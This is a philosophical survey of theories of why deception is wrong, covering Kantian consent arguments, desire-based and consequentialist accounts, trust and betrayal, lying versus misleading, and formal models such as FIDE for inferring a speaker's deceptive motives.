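The lying promise is an imperfect test case because the borrower also takes the lender's money. Korsgaard wants to know what is wrong with lies in themselves, so she sets aside lies told to hurt someone or to cover up a crime. She thinks decent people are regularly tempted by two other kinds, lies that protect their privacy and benevolent lies. She isn't convinced that lies to protect privacy are wrong. Among benevolent lies, she excludes those that protect a third person, whose interests would complicate the case. This leaves the paternalistic lie, told for what the liar takes to be the listener's own good. If that lie is still wrong, the reason can't be a selfish motive or harm to a bystander.

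Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have to say that paternalistic lies usually do more harm than good. Korsgaard thinks most of them would argue that people are usually the best judges of their own good, so the liar is probably mistaken. But consequentialism also requires discoverable facts about what is good for people. If there are such facts, some people should be experts on them, and it would be surprising if everyone were the leading expert on their own life.

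Her other objection appeals to how the victim reacts. People who discover that someone has lied to them for their own good usually resent it and regard the liar as "a presumptuous busybody". On the consequentialist account, they should first find out whether the liar knew better than they did. If so, he did nothing wrong and has no reason to feel guilty. Korsgaard thinks the resentment makes sense if each person has a right to decide what is good in her own life, whether or not she decides well. She compares this with voting. If a political scientist proved that a panel of experts would choose better rulers than voters do, some people would find the proof distressing. Those people don't support universal suffrage only because voters choose well.

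The resentment is better evidence of what people believe than of what is true. A consequentialist could reply that people are better off resenting all paternalistic lies, because liars often overestimate how much they know. A consequentialist could also count the false belief as part of the harm. Fehige and Wessels do this in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, arguing that people want not to have false beliefs. Korsgaard's argument therefore succeeds against the simple consequentialist she describes, but not against all consequentialists.

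She herself thinks a paternalistic lie is justified only where paternalistic force would be, which for adults means an immediate threat to life and limb or a severe inability to reason. She allows encouraging lies to children about how well they are doing, because children need confidence to become independent adults. But many people tell comforting lies to adults who are merely upset, and whom they would never restrain.

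A doctor told Korsgaard about a colleague who had told a patient that he had a terrible illness and would probably die. The patient went home and killed himself, and the colleague decided not to tell patients the truth about such things again. Korsgaard accepts that the news may have left this patient unable to think rationally, but she says that a physician can't conclude this merely from disagreeing with a patient's decision.

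### People who would have agreed

Korsgaard thinks the borrower's lie is just as wrong if the lender would have given him the money even knowing the truth. She compares him to someone who steals a voter's registration card, votes in her place, and then tells her not to worry because he chose the candidate she preferred. The election result is the same, but he has made a decision that belonged to her.

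Korsgaard concedes that the voter may be somewhat less upset when she hears who he voted for. This suggests that losing her say was only part of her complaint. Likewise, a lender who would have refused the loan has lost both her say and $50 she wanted to keep.

*Sexual Consent and Lying About One's Self* similarly concludes that deceiving a sexual partner about one's virtues or vices is especially objectionable, whether or not the truth would have affected the partner's consent.

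Other interpreters of Kant ask what the victim would have had reason to accept. On Derek Parfit's reading, as Kahn describes it, people may treat someone only in ways to which she could rationally consent, which depends partly on the benefits and burdens for everyone involved. If a borrower's child needed medicine, for instance, the lender might have had excellent reasons to give him the money outright. On Parfit's reading, the borrower's concealment is then not enough to show that he wronged her. It would be enough only if hypothetical consent cannot replace an actual chance to refuse.

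### Surprise parties and the murderer at the door

A surprise party also depends on a hidden plan. If friends lie to someone about what is happening on Saturday night, she can't agree to their plan without ruining it. O'Neill replies that the test applies only to a person's fundamental maxim, the basic principle behind their action, and not to everything they intend along the way. She says the jokes and surprises through which friends express affection don't count as deceptions.

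Kahn admits that some readers will find this reply sophistical. The friends surely have deceived the guest of honour in the ordinary sense. O'Neill would do better to say that they deceived her without using her merely as a means. But a doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings can also say that his fundamental principle is kindness, and O'Neill doesn't want to excuse unacceptable paternalism. One relevant difference is that the guest learns the truth within hours and has lost little more than control of an evening, while the patient may make the last important decisions of her life in ignorance. If that is why the party is harmless, then how wrong a deception is depends on how much control the deceiver takes from the other person.

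Kant's most notorious example, from an essay of 1797, is far more serious. A murderer comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is inside. Kant says that the householder must not lie, and that if he does, he may be responsible for what follows. The victim might have slipped out unnoticed, and the murderer, sent away by the lie, might meet him in the street. Kahn reports that the Kant scholar Allen Wood has tried to make this less shocking. Wood thinks Kant was discussing a solemn declaration, like testimony in court. Refusing to commit perjury to save a defendant is at least easier to defend than telling a murderer where to find his victim.

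Korsgaard takes the example at face value and tries to show that a Kantian can permit the lie. She uses another version of the categorical imperative, the Formula of Universal Law, which forbids acting on a principle that one couldn't will everyone to follow. It rules out the lying promise because, if everyone who needed money made false promises, nobody would believe them. But lying to the murderer would still work if everyone lied to murderers, because he has presumably hidden his purpose and so expects the householder to take him for an ordinary caller and answer honestly.

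The Formula of Humanity still forbids the lie, since the murderer has no chance to agree to it. Korsgaard concludes that this formula is an ideal for ordinary dealings with other people, and that someone confronted with evil may depart from it. The Formula of Universal Law sets a minimum that applies even then. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* disputes this solution, arguing that the Formula of Universal Law also forbids the lie.

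Korsgaard's argument from universal law permits lying to the murderer because he conceals his purpose, not because he wants to kill. If he announces that he has come to commit murder, the argument no longer applies, and she thinks the householder may only refuse to answer, unless the murderer uses force to get an answer out of him. Her view therefore has the strange consequence that a murderer who admits his purpose has more protection against lies than one who hides it.

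Korsgaard also considers a man who pretends to be conducting a survey but is really a philanthropist looking for people to help. Someone who knew this could get money by giving false answers. Korsgaard accepts that her argument can't show this to be impermissible, because the philanthropist, like the murderer, has lost his moral protection by deceiving people. She thinks the best response is to tell him that one knows what he is up to. In her view, his method is underhanded, and the generosity of his purpose doesn't excuse him for hiding it.

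### Does the argument need consent?

In a 2010 article that Kahn discusses, the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil objects that the test of possible consent rules out too much, because a person who fights off an attacker doesn't give him a chance to consent, and neither do police officers and judges who enforce the law. Kahn answers on O'Neill's behalf that force isn't the fundamental principle of someone acting in self-defence, and that consent may be possible only where laws protect people from each other. On Korsgaard's behalf, he says that the strict standard belongs to an ideal world, where nobody attacks anyone.

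Pallikkathayil proposes instead that someone treats another person merely as a means if and only if he violates her rights or expresses a denial of her equal standing. She adds that people's rights become definite only within a state. On her account, a Kantian could say that the borrower wrongs the lender by violating her right to her property, and that the party guests do nothing wrong because nobody has a right to accurate information about Saturday night. Hiding one's purpose would then be wrong only if it violated someone's rights or expressed a denial of her equal standing.

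A later article, *The Truth About Deception* (Pallikkathayil, 2019), starts from the observation that the prohibition on lying seems very stringent, even absolute to some, while the prohibition on other forms of deception seems looser. The argument from possible consent doesn't explain this contrast. A buyer misled by a true remark about a cold-weather start is no more able to agree to the seller's plan than one who hears an outright lie. If lying really is worse than paltering, the reason must be something other than the hidden plan.

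Kahn later turned against the consent test. In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, he argues that Kant can't have had it in mind, because Kant thought people could consent to being used merely as a means. A servile person may consent gladly, and Kant thought servility violates one's duty to oneself. Kant also held that unmarried sexual partners use each other merely as means, even if both are willing.

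Kahn also objects to the translation of *einstimmen* in the passage about the lying promise. English translators render it as "agree" or "consent", but he says it is closer to "align" or "attune". He lists twenty passages in which Kant uses the word or its relatives, and in most of them "consent" would be strained or even nonsensical. For example, Kant writes of a person's opinion of his own worth being in *Einstimmung* with the moral law, and an opinion cannot consent to anything. Kahn would drop the consent test without replacing it. He thinks it takes judgment to decide whether someone is using a person merely as a means, and that the answer depends on the agent's intentions, circumstances and culture.

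The example of servility shows that consent doesn't make every use of a person acceptable. The argument about lying relies on a different claim, that using someone is wrong if she has no chance to consent. A servile person who does consent is not a counterexample to that claim.

The point about translation is more serious for anyone who attributes the consent test to Kant. But Kant also says that the lender cannot "contain" the borrower's end in himself, and this doesn't depend on how one translates *einstimmen*. Kahn finds this phrase unclear. The natural reading, at least in this example, is that the lender can't make the borrower's purpose his own when he doesn't know what it is.

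### Is deception worse than coercion?

Korsgaard calls force and deception "the roots of all evil" because force takes away a person's power over what she does and deception takes away her knowledge of what she is doing. Mahon (2024), in *Why deception is worse than coercion*, argues that deception is the worse of the two when both do the same amount of harm, though many people assume the opposite.

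Mahon compares a bank robber with a con artist who pretends to collect money for a church roof. The teller who hands cash to the robber knows that he is using her, and she may resist if she gets the chance. The donor doesn't think of resisting, because he doesn't know he is being used. Mahon thinks deception is worse even than physical force that leaves the victim no choice. Someone dragged out of bed by a kidnapper doesn't help him, but a spy who thinks her own side is picking her up at the airport will hand her bags to her kidnappers. Korsgaard observes in a footnote that lying works only on a being who can reason, so the liar relies on the same capacity he fails to respect.

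She also notes that, if Kant is right about lying, it would be better to stop the murderer at the door by force than by a lie. Samuel Johnson had said he would lie to a murderer who asked which way his victim had gone, and Cardinal Newman later suggested knocking the man down and calling the police instead.

Mahon then argues that coercion is sometimes permissible but deception never is. He takes an example from Joseph Betz, in which police surround a house where a murderer is hiding. Betz thinks they may kill the man if he fights back, but may not get him to surrender by falsely promising not to prosecute him for murder. Mahon argues that everyone, including the fugitive, can agree to a rule that allows the police to kill someone who threatens innocent lives when there is no other way to stop him. But he says nobody can agree to be deceived. Someone who agreed to be deceived about a particular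 matter would know the truth about it, and someone who agreed to be deceived in general would no longer trust the deceiver.

This claim is too strong. Poker players agree to a game that includes bluffing, and they still fall for bluffs. Citizens can agree to a law that permits undercover policing, and a drug dealer who knows about the law may still sell to an officer without realising she is one. Korsgaard's murderer can be deceived for the same reason, even if every householder has announced that he lies to murderers. If advance agreement to a rule can justify shooting the fugitive, it could presumably also justify some deception. Mahon's claim is more plausible about the fugitive, who knows he is talking to the police and would have little reason to believe them if a rule allowed them to deceive him.

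Mahon's comparison does capture the humiliation that victims of fraud often feel at having helped. Whether this makes deception worse than coercion is less clear. The donor could have kept his money by asking the church about its roof, while the teller had a gun to her head. On Korsgaard's argument, a free decision requires both the knowledge he lacked and the power she lacked, but the argument doesn't establish which loss is greater.

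### The hidden end and the false belief

In the lying promise, the borrower hides his end by creating a false belief, so it is hard to tell whether the hidden end or the false belief wrongs the lender. This is partly because "end" can mean two things. Korsgaard uses it for the result that the lender's action helps produce, which is that the borrower keeps her money indefinitely. The borrower may also have a further purpose, such as paying off a gambling debt, but people don't generally have to explain their further purposes. A grocery clerk who sells flour doesn't know whether it is for a birthday cake, and she has no complaint if it is.

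The end that Korsgaard says the liar hides is therefore not the same as an ulterior motive in Isaac and Bridewell's sense. The gambling debt may explain why the borrower put getting the money above telling the truth, but the lender most needed to know that she wouldn't get it back. The same distinction helps with the car seller. His wish to make a sale was obvious from the start, but he hid what kind of purchase the buyer was making. He got the buyer to pay for a car with bad wheels when the buyer had agreed to pay for one with good wheels.

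On this interpretation, hiding a motive isn't necessarily wrong, and being open about one doesn't excuse deception. Nicole, who asked her neighbour to help with a shelf so that he would feel useful again, told him accurately what she wanted him to do and hid only why it mattered to her. Her plan would probably have failed if he had known the reason, so O'Neill's test, applied strictly, seems to count against her. Korsgaard might be uneasy too, since she quotes Kant as saying that whatever "militates against frankness lowers the dignity of man", and she applies this even to tidying up an anecdote to get the reaction one wants. Those who think Nicole treated her neighbour well have good reason to find that standard too demanding.

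Other lies leave the listener with a false belief without getting her to do anything. Suppose a dying woman asks whether her son has found work, and her daughter says yes, although he hasn't. The woman changes no plans and spends no money because of the answer, so it is hard to say what end she has contributed to. Korsgaard would still object that the mother, by asking, decided that she wanted to know, and the daughter overruled her. This complaint is reasonable, but it rests on a right to decide what to know, whereas the lender's rests on a right to refuse to serve someone else's purpose.

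Donald Wilson, in *Norms of Truthfulness and Non-Deception in Kantian Ethics*, thinks that relying on the example of the lying promise has led Kantians to an overly general and rigid presumption against deception. He suggests starting instead from Kant's discussion of self-deception and from respect for a person's inner freedom. That approach might fit the case of the dying woman better, since the daughter interfered with her mother's thoughts rather than her mother's actions.

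The Kantian argument explains why the buyer would feel differently about an honest mistake, because a sincere seller would not have used the buyer's ignorance to control what he bought. On this account, the speaker's hidden goal is part of what makes deception bad, but only when the speaker pursues it by taking away a decision that was someone else's to make.

The argument is harder to apply to speakers who aren't trying to direct anyone. The student who denies cheating to a dean who already knows the truth doesn't take any decision away from the dean. Larry, who makes up beautiful answers to questions because he enjoys it, doesn't care what his listeners do next, yet they would have every right to be annoyed. The argument also doesn't explain why the lie about the wheels would hurt the buyer more coming from his brother than from a dealer, since both would have deprived him of the same decision.

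## Rival moral accounts: false belief, harm and broken trust

Larry takes no decision away from the people he entertains with beautiful inventions, but he leaves them with false beliefs, and that alone may give them reason to complain. Many philosophers explain what is bad about deception without making the deceiver's hidden goal central. Some focus on how a false belief affects the person who holds it, and others on the trust she placed in the speaker.

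### False belief as part of the harm

Fehige and Wessels ask what is wrong with causing someone to hold a false belief, however one does it. Their answer comes from a general theory they call desire-based ethics, which gets from desires to duties in four steps:

1. People want some things for their own sake and not as a means to anything else. Such a desire counts as fulfilled if the thing is so and frustrated if it isn't, whatever the person believes about it.
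2. A person's welfare is the fulfilment of her desires, taking into account how many there are, how strong they are and how long they last.
3. The value of a world depends on how much welfare each person in it has. Fehige and Wessels leave open whether only the total matters, or whether equality or the position of the worst off matters too.
4. People ought to bring about as much value as they can.

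The first step implies that people can be harmed without ever knowing it. Suppose Mary, on her deathbed, makes a friend secretly promise to get her novel published. If only pleasure mattered, the friend could throw the manuscript away once Mary had died happy. But Mary wanted the novel published, not the pleasure of expecting it, so on this theory breaking the promise harms her.

Fehige and Wessels add that most people, most of the time, want not to be wrong about most things. They want this for its own sake, though they rarely think about it. A false belief therefore frustrates a desire, and that is itself a loss of welfare, even if the belief never leads to a foolish action. This helps explain how the dying woman was harmed when her daughter lied to her about her son's job, since she wanted to know the truth about him and was left with a false belief.

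One objection is that the argument is too broad, since it implies that childlessness harms people who want children in the same way. Fehige and Wessels accept this implication. Another objection is that the argument shows no harm when a person doesn't care whether she is right about something. They mostly accept this too, and say that respecting truth regardless of anyone's welfare would turn truth into an idol.

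Fehige and Wessels wonder whether believing something might bring with it a desire not to believe it falsely. Suppose that believing there is a frog means having a mental picture that one tends to have only when there is a frog, and that desiring something just means tending towards it. Then anyone who falsely believes there is a frog also tends not to believe it falsely, and so desires not to. They suspect that this argument fails somewhere. Even if it works, a desire that amounts to little more than reliable eyesight seems a weak basis for a complaint.

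Fehige and Wessels deliberately leave the speaker's intentions out of the four steps, and they doubt that a motive can make deception wrong by itself. They discuss the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's example of Bette, who has breast cancer and for a while deceives close friends about it. As they read Shiffrin, Bette would act rightly if she had a good justification in mind, but wrongly if she had an equally good one available and hadn't bothered to think about it, even if her words and their effects were the same. They find it hard to see how a thought that affects nobody's welfare could make that difference.

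The car buyer's reaction is a problem for them, because the desire not to be wrong can't explain why he would resent a liar more than an honestly mistaken seller. They could add another desire, and they mention in a footnote that some ways of causing false beliefs frustrate people's desire to have the speaker as a friend. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests more broadly that most people want honest and open relationships, and that every lie thwarts that preference, even a lie they see through. Stokke (2016) discusses this suggestion in *Lies, Harm, and Practical Interests*.

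Stokke thinks that appealing to a preference against being lied to gives up much of what made harm an attractive explanation. Harm was supposed to explain why lying is wrong by identifying something bad other than the lie itself, and this preference doesn't do that. People may also have the preference because they hate being used for purposes they can't see. If so, the explanation still depends on the speaker's hidden goal, since that is what people want to avoid.

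### Misdirected actions and eroded trust

Consequentialists have usually objected to deception because false beliefs make actions go wrong. A deceived buyer, for example, may drive home on failing wheels. Fehige and Wessels count this kind of harm too, but they think philosophers have neglected cases where people are mistaken about what they themselves want. Someone who is mistaken in this way may build a whole way of life around the wrong things. Fehige and Wessels add that large sectors of the economy make a business of causing such mistakes, and that philosophers tend to miss this when their examples are of two people discussing their love lives.

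Lies also damage trust and cooperation, as Sissela Bok discussed in her 1978 book *Lying*. Consequentialists can use this harm to distinguish the liar from the honestly mistaken seller, since only the liar, once caught, gives the buyer reason to doubt everything else he says. Bok's objection goes beyond these consequences and comes close to the Kantian complaint. In a passage that Stokke quotes, she says that people who discover an important lie see that the liar manipulated them and kept them from choosing on the best information available.

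Deception also damages trust mainly when somebody finds out. Stokke retells Kagan's story of a businessman who dies content, thinking he has a loving family, the respect of his community and a successful company. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, his neighbours wanted his donations, and his partner was embezzling. He never lost his trust in any of them. A consequentialist who cares only about how people feel has trouble finding anything wrong with his life, but Fehige and Wessels can say that he wanted a loving family and didn't have one.

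### Trust and the invitation to trust

In an influential 1986 essay, Annette Baier described trusting someone as relying on their goodwill, which leaves the truster vulnerable if that goodwill ends. But relying on goodwill can't be all there is to trust because, as Cogley points out, a swindler like Bernie Madoff could rely on a victim's goodwill to draw her into his scheme without trusting her. Philosophers have often used the feeling of betrayal as a test instead, reasoning that if it would make sense for someone to feel betrayed, she must have trusted. Cogley complains that they have said little about what betrayal is.

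In *Betraying Trust*, O'Neil (2017) sets out the conditions an obligation must meet for breaking it to count as a betrayal of trust. Only the trusted person can break it, and doing so wrongs the truster in particular. It requires her to do exactly what the truster trusts her to do. It arises only if the truster really does trust her and she knows it.

These conditions are hard to meet. In O'Neil's example, Andy goes to a conference and relies on Sara to feed his laboratory mice. She finds out that he is relying on her, but she never offered and it isn't her job. If the mice starve, Andy's dissertation will fall two years behind, so Sara may have a duty to help. But anyone else in a position to help would have the same duty, and Sara could meet it by warning Andy in time or by getting someone else to feed the mice. If she did neither, she might be callous, but she wouldn't have betrayed him.

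The main reason for thinking that betrayal requires an invitation to trust is that people could otherwise place strangers under special obligations just by trusting them. If Sara had offered to feed the mice, she would have a duty of her own, more demanding than a bystander's.

But O'Neil doesn't think an invitation is enough. Sara could encourage Andy to rely on her while openly reserving the right to change her mind, and she would still owe him only a timely warning. If she promised, she would have to feed the mice herself, but she would owe him that even if he didn't trust her. O'Neil concludes that trust doesn't create a duty where none existed. When someone already has an obligation, expecting her to meet it honours her, and she betrays the trust if she doesn't live up to that honour. On his view she must know about the trust, but that doesn't mean she must have invited it.

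In conversation the two conditions usually go together, because asserting something both invites the listener's trust and gives her a right to expect that the speaker believes it. Chisholm and Feehan argued for this right in a passage quoted in *Why Lying is Worse Than Trickery*. *Lying, Deception and Kant* calls lying a form of treason and ranks it below breaking a promise made in good faith. Someone who breaks such a promise has stopped inviting trust by the time he breaks it, while a liar invites trust and betrays it at the same time. The FBI agents listening to Mickey's phone call can't complain of betrayal, because he never invited their trust.

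Bernard Williams, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), treated sincerity as a kind of trustworthiness. He also observed, in a remark Stokke quotes, that people today find it natural to say that deceiving someone is wrong because it uses or manipulates them. The two ideas are compatible, since a liar usually has to be relied on by the people he uses. Schmetkamp (2010), in *Was ist falsch an der Lüge?* ("What Is Wrong with Lying?"), combines them, arguing that a lie violates both the listener's autonomy and her trust.

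A combined account explains why the lie about the wheels would hurt more if the buyer's brother told it, because he would also be failing someone with good reason to expect more of him. The account also covers Larry, who invites his listeners' trust each time he answers a question, whatever he hopes to gain by answering.

A lie betrays little trust when nobody expects the truth. Strudler notes in *Incommensurable Goods, Rightful Lies, and the Wrongness of Fraud* that the law often tolerates a negotiator's lie about her reservation price, the worst price she would accept. The student who denies cheating doesn't betray the dean either. If his denial is still wrong, it must be wrong for another reason, and Stokke suggests that it obstructs justice. Stokke thinks lies are wrong for different reasons in different cases, which seems more promising than explaining them all as betrayals.

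### Data collected for a hidden purpose

*Machine Learning Manipulation as Treachery*, a recent article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, concerns companies such as Facebook that use machine learning to work out from personal data when individual users are most vulnerable. It identifies a wrong in how the companies got the data, whereas most of the debate has been about how they then influence people. The companies led users to believe that recommendation systems existed to personalise their experience, when the primary purpose was to discover their weak points.

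The article argues that several explanations of why this was wrong are inadequate, including a lack of informed consent, deception about commercial intent, and domination. It proposes that the companies committed treachery, which it defines as deception that aims to gain power over the victim by co-opting her agency. The users themselves supplied the means of gaining that power by clicking and scrolling. Treachery is a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning it always counts against an action, though other considerations may outweigh it. It remains a wrong even if the company never uses the power it has gained.

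A company might reply that its recommendations really were personal, and that it learned about users' weak moments only as a by-product. If that were true, the charge of treachery would fail, because it depends on the deception's purpose. The hidden goal matters here in a way that it doesn't for Fehige and Wessels, but only because it is a particular kind of goal. A company that hid its wish to sell more advertising, and learned nothing that gave it power over anyone, might be deceptive without being treacherous.

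### Is misleading better than lying?

PhilPapers' *Lying vs misleading* retells a standard example of deceiving without lying. Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when his pursuers, who didn't recognise him, asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He said "Not far away" and rowed past them. He would have had the same goal if he had lied by naming a distant town. If only the speaker's goal mattered, his choice of answer should make no moral difference.

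Jennifer Saul, in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), argues that misleading is generally no better than lying when everything else is held fixed, so someone who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. She allows exceptions in special contexts, such as the witness box, according to Times Higher Education's review of *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*.

A traditional defence of misleading is that the listener shares the blame because she draws the false conclusion herself. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, agrees with Saul that this defence fails. A listener can't decline to draw such conclusions, because conversation depends on assuming that the other person is cooperating. And a victim's part in her own misfortune doesn't generally make the wrongdoer's conduct better.

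Webber nevertheless thinks people should condemn lying more severely than misleading, because it does more damage to a speaker's credibility. A listener who catches a speaker misleading her can stop trusting his hints and still trust his plain statements. If she catches him lying, she can't trust either, since hints depend on the assumption that he is saying what he believes. In a television interview, Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former British Home Secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times within two minutes, and Howard never answered it. He was obviously trying to mislead, but he didn't lie, and Webber suggests that this may even have made his plain statements more credible.

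Webber extends the argument to bullshit, which Frankfurt called a greater enemy of the truth than lies. Listeners can't assume that a bullshitter believes what he says, but they can still assume that he doesn't believe it's false. If they ask whether he believes it, he has to back down or lie. So Webber places bullshit between misleading and lying.

Follow-up questions help only listeners who are already suspicious, and a good palter arouses no suspicion. Webber's argument is much easier to defend as a policy for a society that needs reliable informants than as an explanation of why one victim has a stronger complaint than another.

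Alan Strudler thinks lying differs from misleading in what it does to the victim. On his view, as Webber reports it, lying takes away more of her control over the conversation. She can question a hint without accusing anyone, but questioning a plain statement makes trust collapse. Webber thinks Strudler hasn't explained why, and offers his own account of credibility as the explanation. Joseph Ellin's argument, which appears in *Why Lying is a Greater Wrong than Trickery*, compares what people would have to do to protect themselves. They could guard against being misled by believing what they hear but drawing no inferences from it without independent evidence, whereas guarding against lies would mean believing nothing they hear without such evidence. But drawing no inferences is a greater burden than it looks, because someone who did this would misunderstand most of what people said to her.

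Rees (2014), in *Better lie!*, also appeals to trust but argues that misleading is generally worse than lying. A liar exploits only the listener's willingness to accept what he asserts, while a misleader also exploits her willingness to work out what he means. Rees concludes that a deceiver should lie unless there is a compelling moral reason to mislead instead.

Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, appeals to fairness to defend the ordinary view that lying is worse than misleading. She follows the philosopher David Lewis, who held that words have their meanings only because speakers keep to conventions of truthfulness and trust. A liar enjoys the benefits of language without doing her share to maintain it, whereas a misleader keeps to the convention of truthfulness. There is therefore always one more reason against lying than against misleading.

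The need to maintain a shared language may be only a small reason to object to a lie. In one of Berstler's examples, John asks his supervisor, Professor Smith, what he thinks of a paper. Smith hates John and has spotted a devastating error, but he wants John to embarrass himself at the department conference. He says, truthfully, "You raised such important questions." Berstler thinks it would have been worse to tell John that the paper was strong. Perhaps it would, but once John has been humiliated, he will hardly be complaining about damage to the language. Smith would have had the same aim, and let John walk into the same humiliation, in either case.

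### The accounts compared on four cases

The table shows roughly what each account implies about four cases. The Kantian column is based on the argument that a deceiver wrongs people by giving them no chance to consent to what he is using them for.

| Case | Desire-based | Consequentialist | Trust | Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind lie: Judith tells her brother Quentin that his disgusting cake is delicious | Some harm, which his pleasure may outweigh | Usually harmless | Depends on what he trusts her to do | Wrong, because he asked for her opinion |
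| Innocent error: a seller wrongly believes that worn wheels are good | The same harm as a lie | The same immediate harm, but less damage to trust | No betrayal | The seller isn't using the buyer |
| True statement meant to mislead: Smith praises John's questions | The same harm as a lie | The same harm to John, perhaps less to Smith's credibility | A betrayal, though theorists disagree on how it compares with a lie | Wrong for the same reason as a lie |
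| Hidden aim: a neighbour chats about a woman's holiday to learn when her house will be empty | Harm only if she wants to know why he is asking | Bad if it makes a burglary more likely | A betrayal, if she trusted him with the dates | Wrong, because she can't agree to what she is helping with |

The kind lie, also adapted from Berstler, favours the accounts that weigh harms. Stokke suggests that the less a subject bears on the listener's decisions, the less harm a lie must prevent to be permissible. If Quentin is only serving dessert, Judith may lie to spare his feelings, but if he is about to open a bakery, she needs a much better reason. A Kantian can answer that Judith is deciding for Quentin which of his plans matter, and that she may not know about the bakery. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan considers a compromise on which manipulation is justified only if its target would endorse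 both the means and the end. Quentin might endorse his sister's kind lie about a cake. A trust theorist would add that Judith hasn't betrayed Quentin if he was relying on her for encouragement rather than an honest judgment.

The trust and Kantian accounts both explain why the buyer has less to resent when the error is innocent. Fehige and Wessels could reply that resentment is about blame, not harm, and that the harm is the same either way. That would be reasonable, but they would be conceding that false belief doesn't explain why people mind deception more than mistakes.

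A speaker can also be at fault for a false belief he didn't mean to cause. Shiffrin discusses an advertisement saying that hospitals recommend acetaminophen, "the aspirin-free pain reliever in Anacin-3", more than any other pain reliever. Readers tended to conclude, wrongly, that hospitals mostly prescribed Anacin-3. Shiffrin thinks the advertiser was negligent even if he didn't intend this, because he owed his readers care about what they would believe. Trust theorists can agree, since someone who invites others to rely on his words also invites them to rely on his care in choosing them.

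The Kantian argument handles the case of the misleading professor most simply, because John can't agree to a plan for his own humiliation whether or not Smith lies. The case is harder for trust theorists who think the betrayal consists in asserting what one doesn't believe, since Smith didn't do that. They can follow Rees and say that John trusted what Smith implied as well as what he said. Fehige and Wessels would say that John wanted to be right about his paper, but this leaves out Smith's malice.

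Accounts based on false belief have the most difficulty with hidden aims. Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023) describes a speaker who argues for something he believes is true and justified, but deliberately leaves out accurate evidence that he fears would mislead his listener into rejecting it. If he succeeds, she may well end up with a true belief. Fehige and Wessels can object only if she also wanted to know about the missing evidence or about his strategy. The woman who talks about her holiday has no false belief about it, and she may never have formed any belief about why her neighbour asked.

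What he did seems best described as treachery, because he got her to give him power over her without her realising it. He also acted wrongly on the Kantian argument, but a strict version of that argument would put him in the same category as Nicole with her shelf, who neither sought nor gained any power over her neighbour that he would have reason to fear.

Consequentialists could say that power over other people is objectionable only because it is dangerous. But suppose the neighbour learns the dates of the woman's holiday, has a stroke that evening, and never leaves his bed again. Her house is as safe as before, yet she would probably still be horrified if she later found out why he had been so interested in her holiday.

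## Models of how a listener infers a speaker's motive

The woman could hardly have told from her neighbour's questions what he was after, since a friend would have asked about her holiday in much the same words. To suspect him, she would have had to consider what he might want and how her answers could help him get it. Researchers in several fields have tried to model this reasoning formally. Some models only describe what a listener has to keep track of, while others calculate what she should conclude.

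### Jones, Pratt and the promotion

Isaac and Bridewell designed their model, FIDE (Framework for Identifying Deceptive Entities), for conversations in which a listener has only the speaker's words to go on, as in an online chat with a stranger. They concentrate on what happens when a speaker contradicts something the listener believes. In their main example, Pratt tells Jones at the office that Smith got his promotion by flattering the boss. Jones thinks Smith earned it, and has to decide what to make of the remark.

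A program using FIDE on Jones's behalf would start with a model of Jones, divided into beliefs and goals. Jones's beliefs include the proposition that Smith earned his promotion, which Isaac and Bridewell call P. The program then adds a model of Pratt, also divided into beliefs and goals, inside Jones's beliefs, because it contains only what Jones thinks about Pratt.

Jones's model of Pratt inherits Jones's beliefs by default, but not his goals. Jones assumes that Pratt agrees with him about everything, including the promotion, until he has reason to think otherwise. The program therefore stores only their differences, not the thousands of things that two colleagues both take for granted. If Jones decides that Pratt sincerely attributes the promotion to flattery, the program adds not(P) to Pratt's beliefs, and the model of Pratt no longer inherits P.

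Pratt might also have no idea why Smith got the job. If Isaac and Bridewell simply left P out of his model, he would inherit it from Jones, so they use a special marker, ig(P). It means that Pratt doesn't know whether P is true, and it blocks the inheritance just as not(P) does. Pratt is aware of his ignorance in this case. FIDE can't represent a person who doesn't realise there is something he doesn't know.

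The program needs a third model to represent a lie. Pratt now believes P, by inheritance, but he wants Jones to believe not(P), so the program attaches to Pratt's goals a model of Jones with that false belief. It can then infer that Pratt has an ulterior motive, a goal he ranks above truthfulness. Pandering requires a fourth model, because Jones believes that Pratt believes that Jones wants Pratt to believe not(P). This pattern is so distinctive that Isaac and Bridewell suggest giving the program a special rule for recognising it. Bullshit has no such distinctive pattern. Jones can conclude that Pratt doesn't know why Smith got the promotion and that some goal matters more to him than the truth, but he can't tell from this what the goal is.

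Isaac and Bridewell reduce the classification to two questions, whether Pratt has an ulterior motive and what he believes about the promotion.

| What Jones thinks Pratt believes | Pratt has an ulterior motive | Pratt has no ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|
| Smith earned the promotion | Lying | Misspeaking |
| Pratt has no idea either way | Bullshit | Ignorance |
| Smith got it by flattery | Paltering | False belief |

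A remark in any row of the middle column may also be pandering, if Pratt thinks Jones already blames flattery.

Knowing what a speaker wants helps a listener work out what the speaker knows, and vice versa. If Jones knows that Pratt wants to stir up trouble in the office, he can conclude that Pratt is being deceptive, and only has to ask whether Pratt has any evidence of favouritism. If he knows that Pratt was away all last month and has no inside knowledge, he can ask whether Pratt is fishing for information or bullshitting.

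The table is harder to apply to paltering. Suppose Smith really does flatter Bartleby, and Pratt, who knows that Smith deserved the promotion, mentions the flattery to make Jones think otherwise. Pratt believes what he said but not what he implied. The table classifies him as a palterer if Jones applies it to what he said, and as a liar if Jones applies it to what he implied.

The table also treats Jones's own opinion as given, and Isaac and Bridewell say explicitly that it doesn't matter here whether he is right. So if Smith did owe his promotion to flattery, Jones would put an honest and well-informed Pratt in the "false belief" category, or a worse one. A listener should sometimes change his own mind when someone contradicts him, but the table includes no way to decide when he should.

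### How much the listener needs to know

Isaac and Bridewell offer a rough recipe for reaching a diagnosis:

1. Set aside any kinds of ignorance or deception that the context makes unlikely. Bullshit, for example, is common at the water cooler but unlikely on the witness stand.
2. Decide how precise the diagnosis has to be before one can act on it.
3. Check for a distinctive pattern, such as the one for pandering.
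4. Ask whether the speaker has an ulterior motive.
5. Ask what the speaker believes about the claim.
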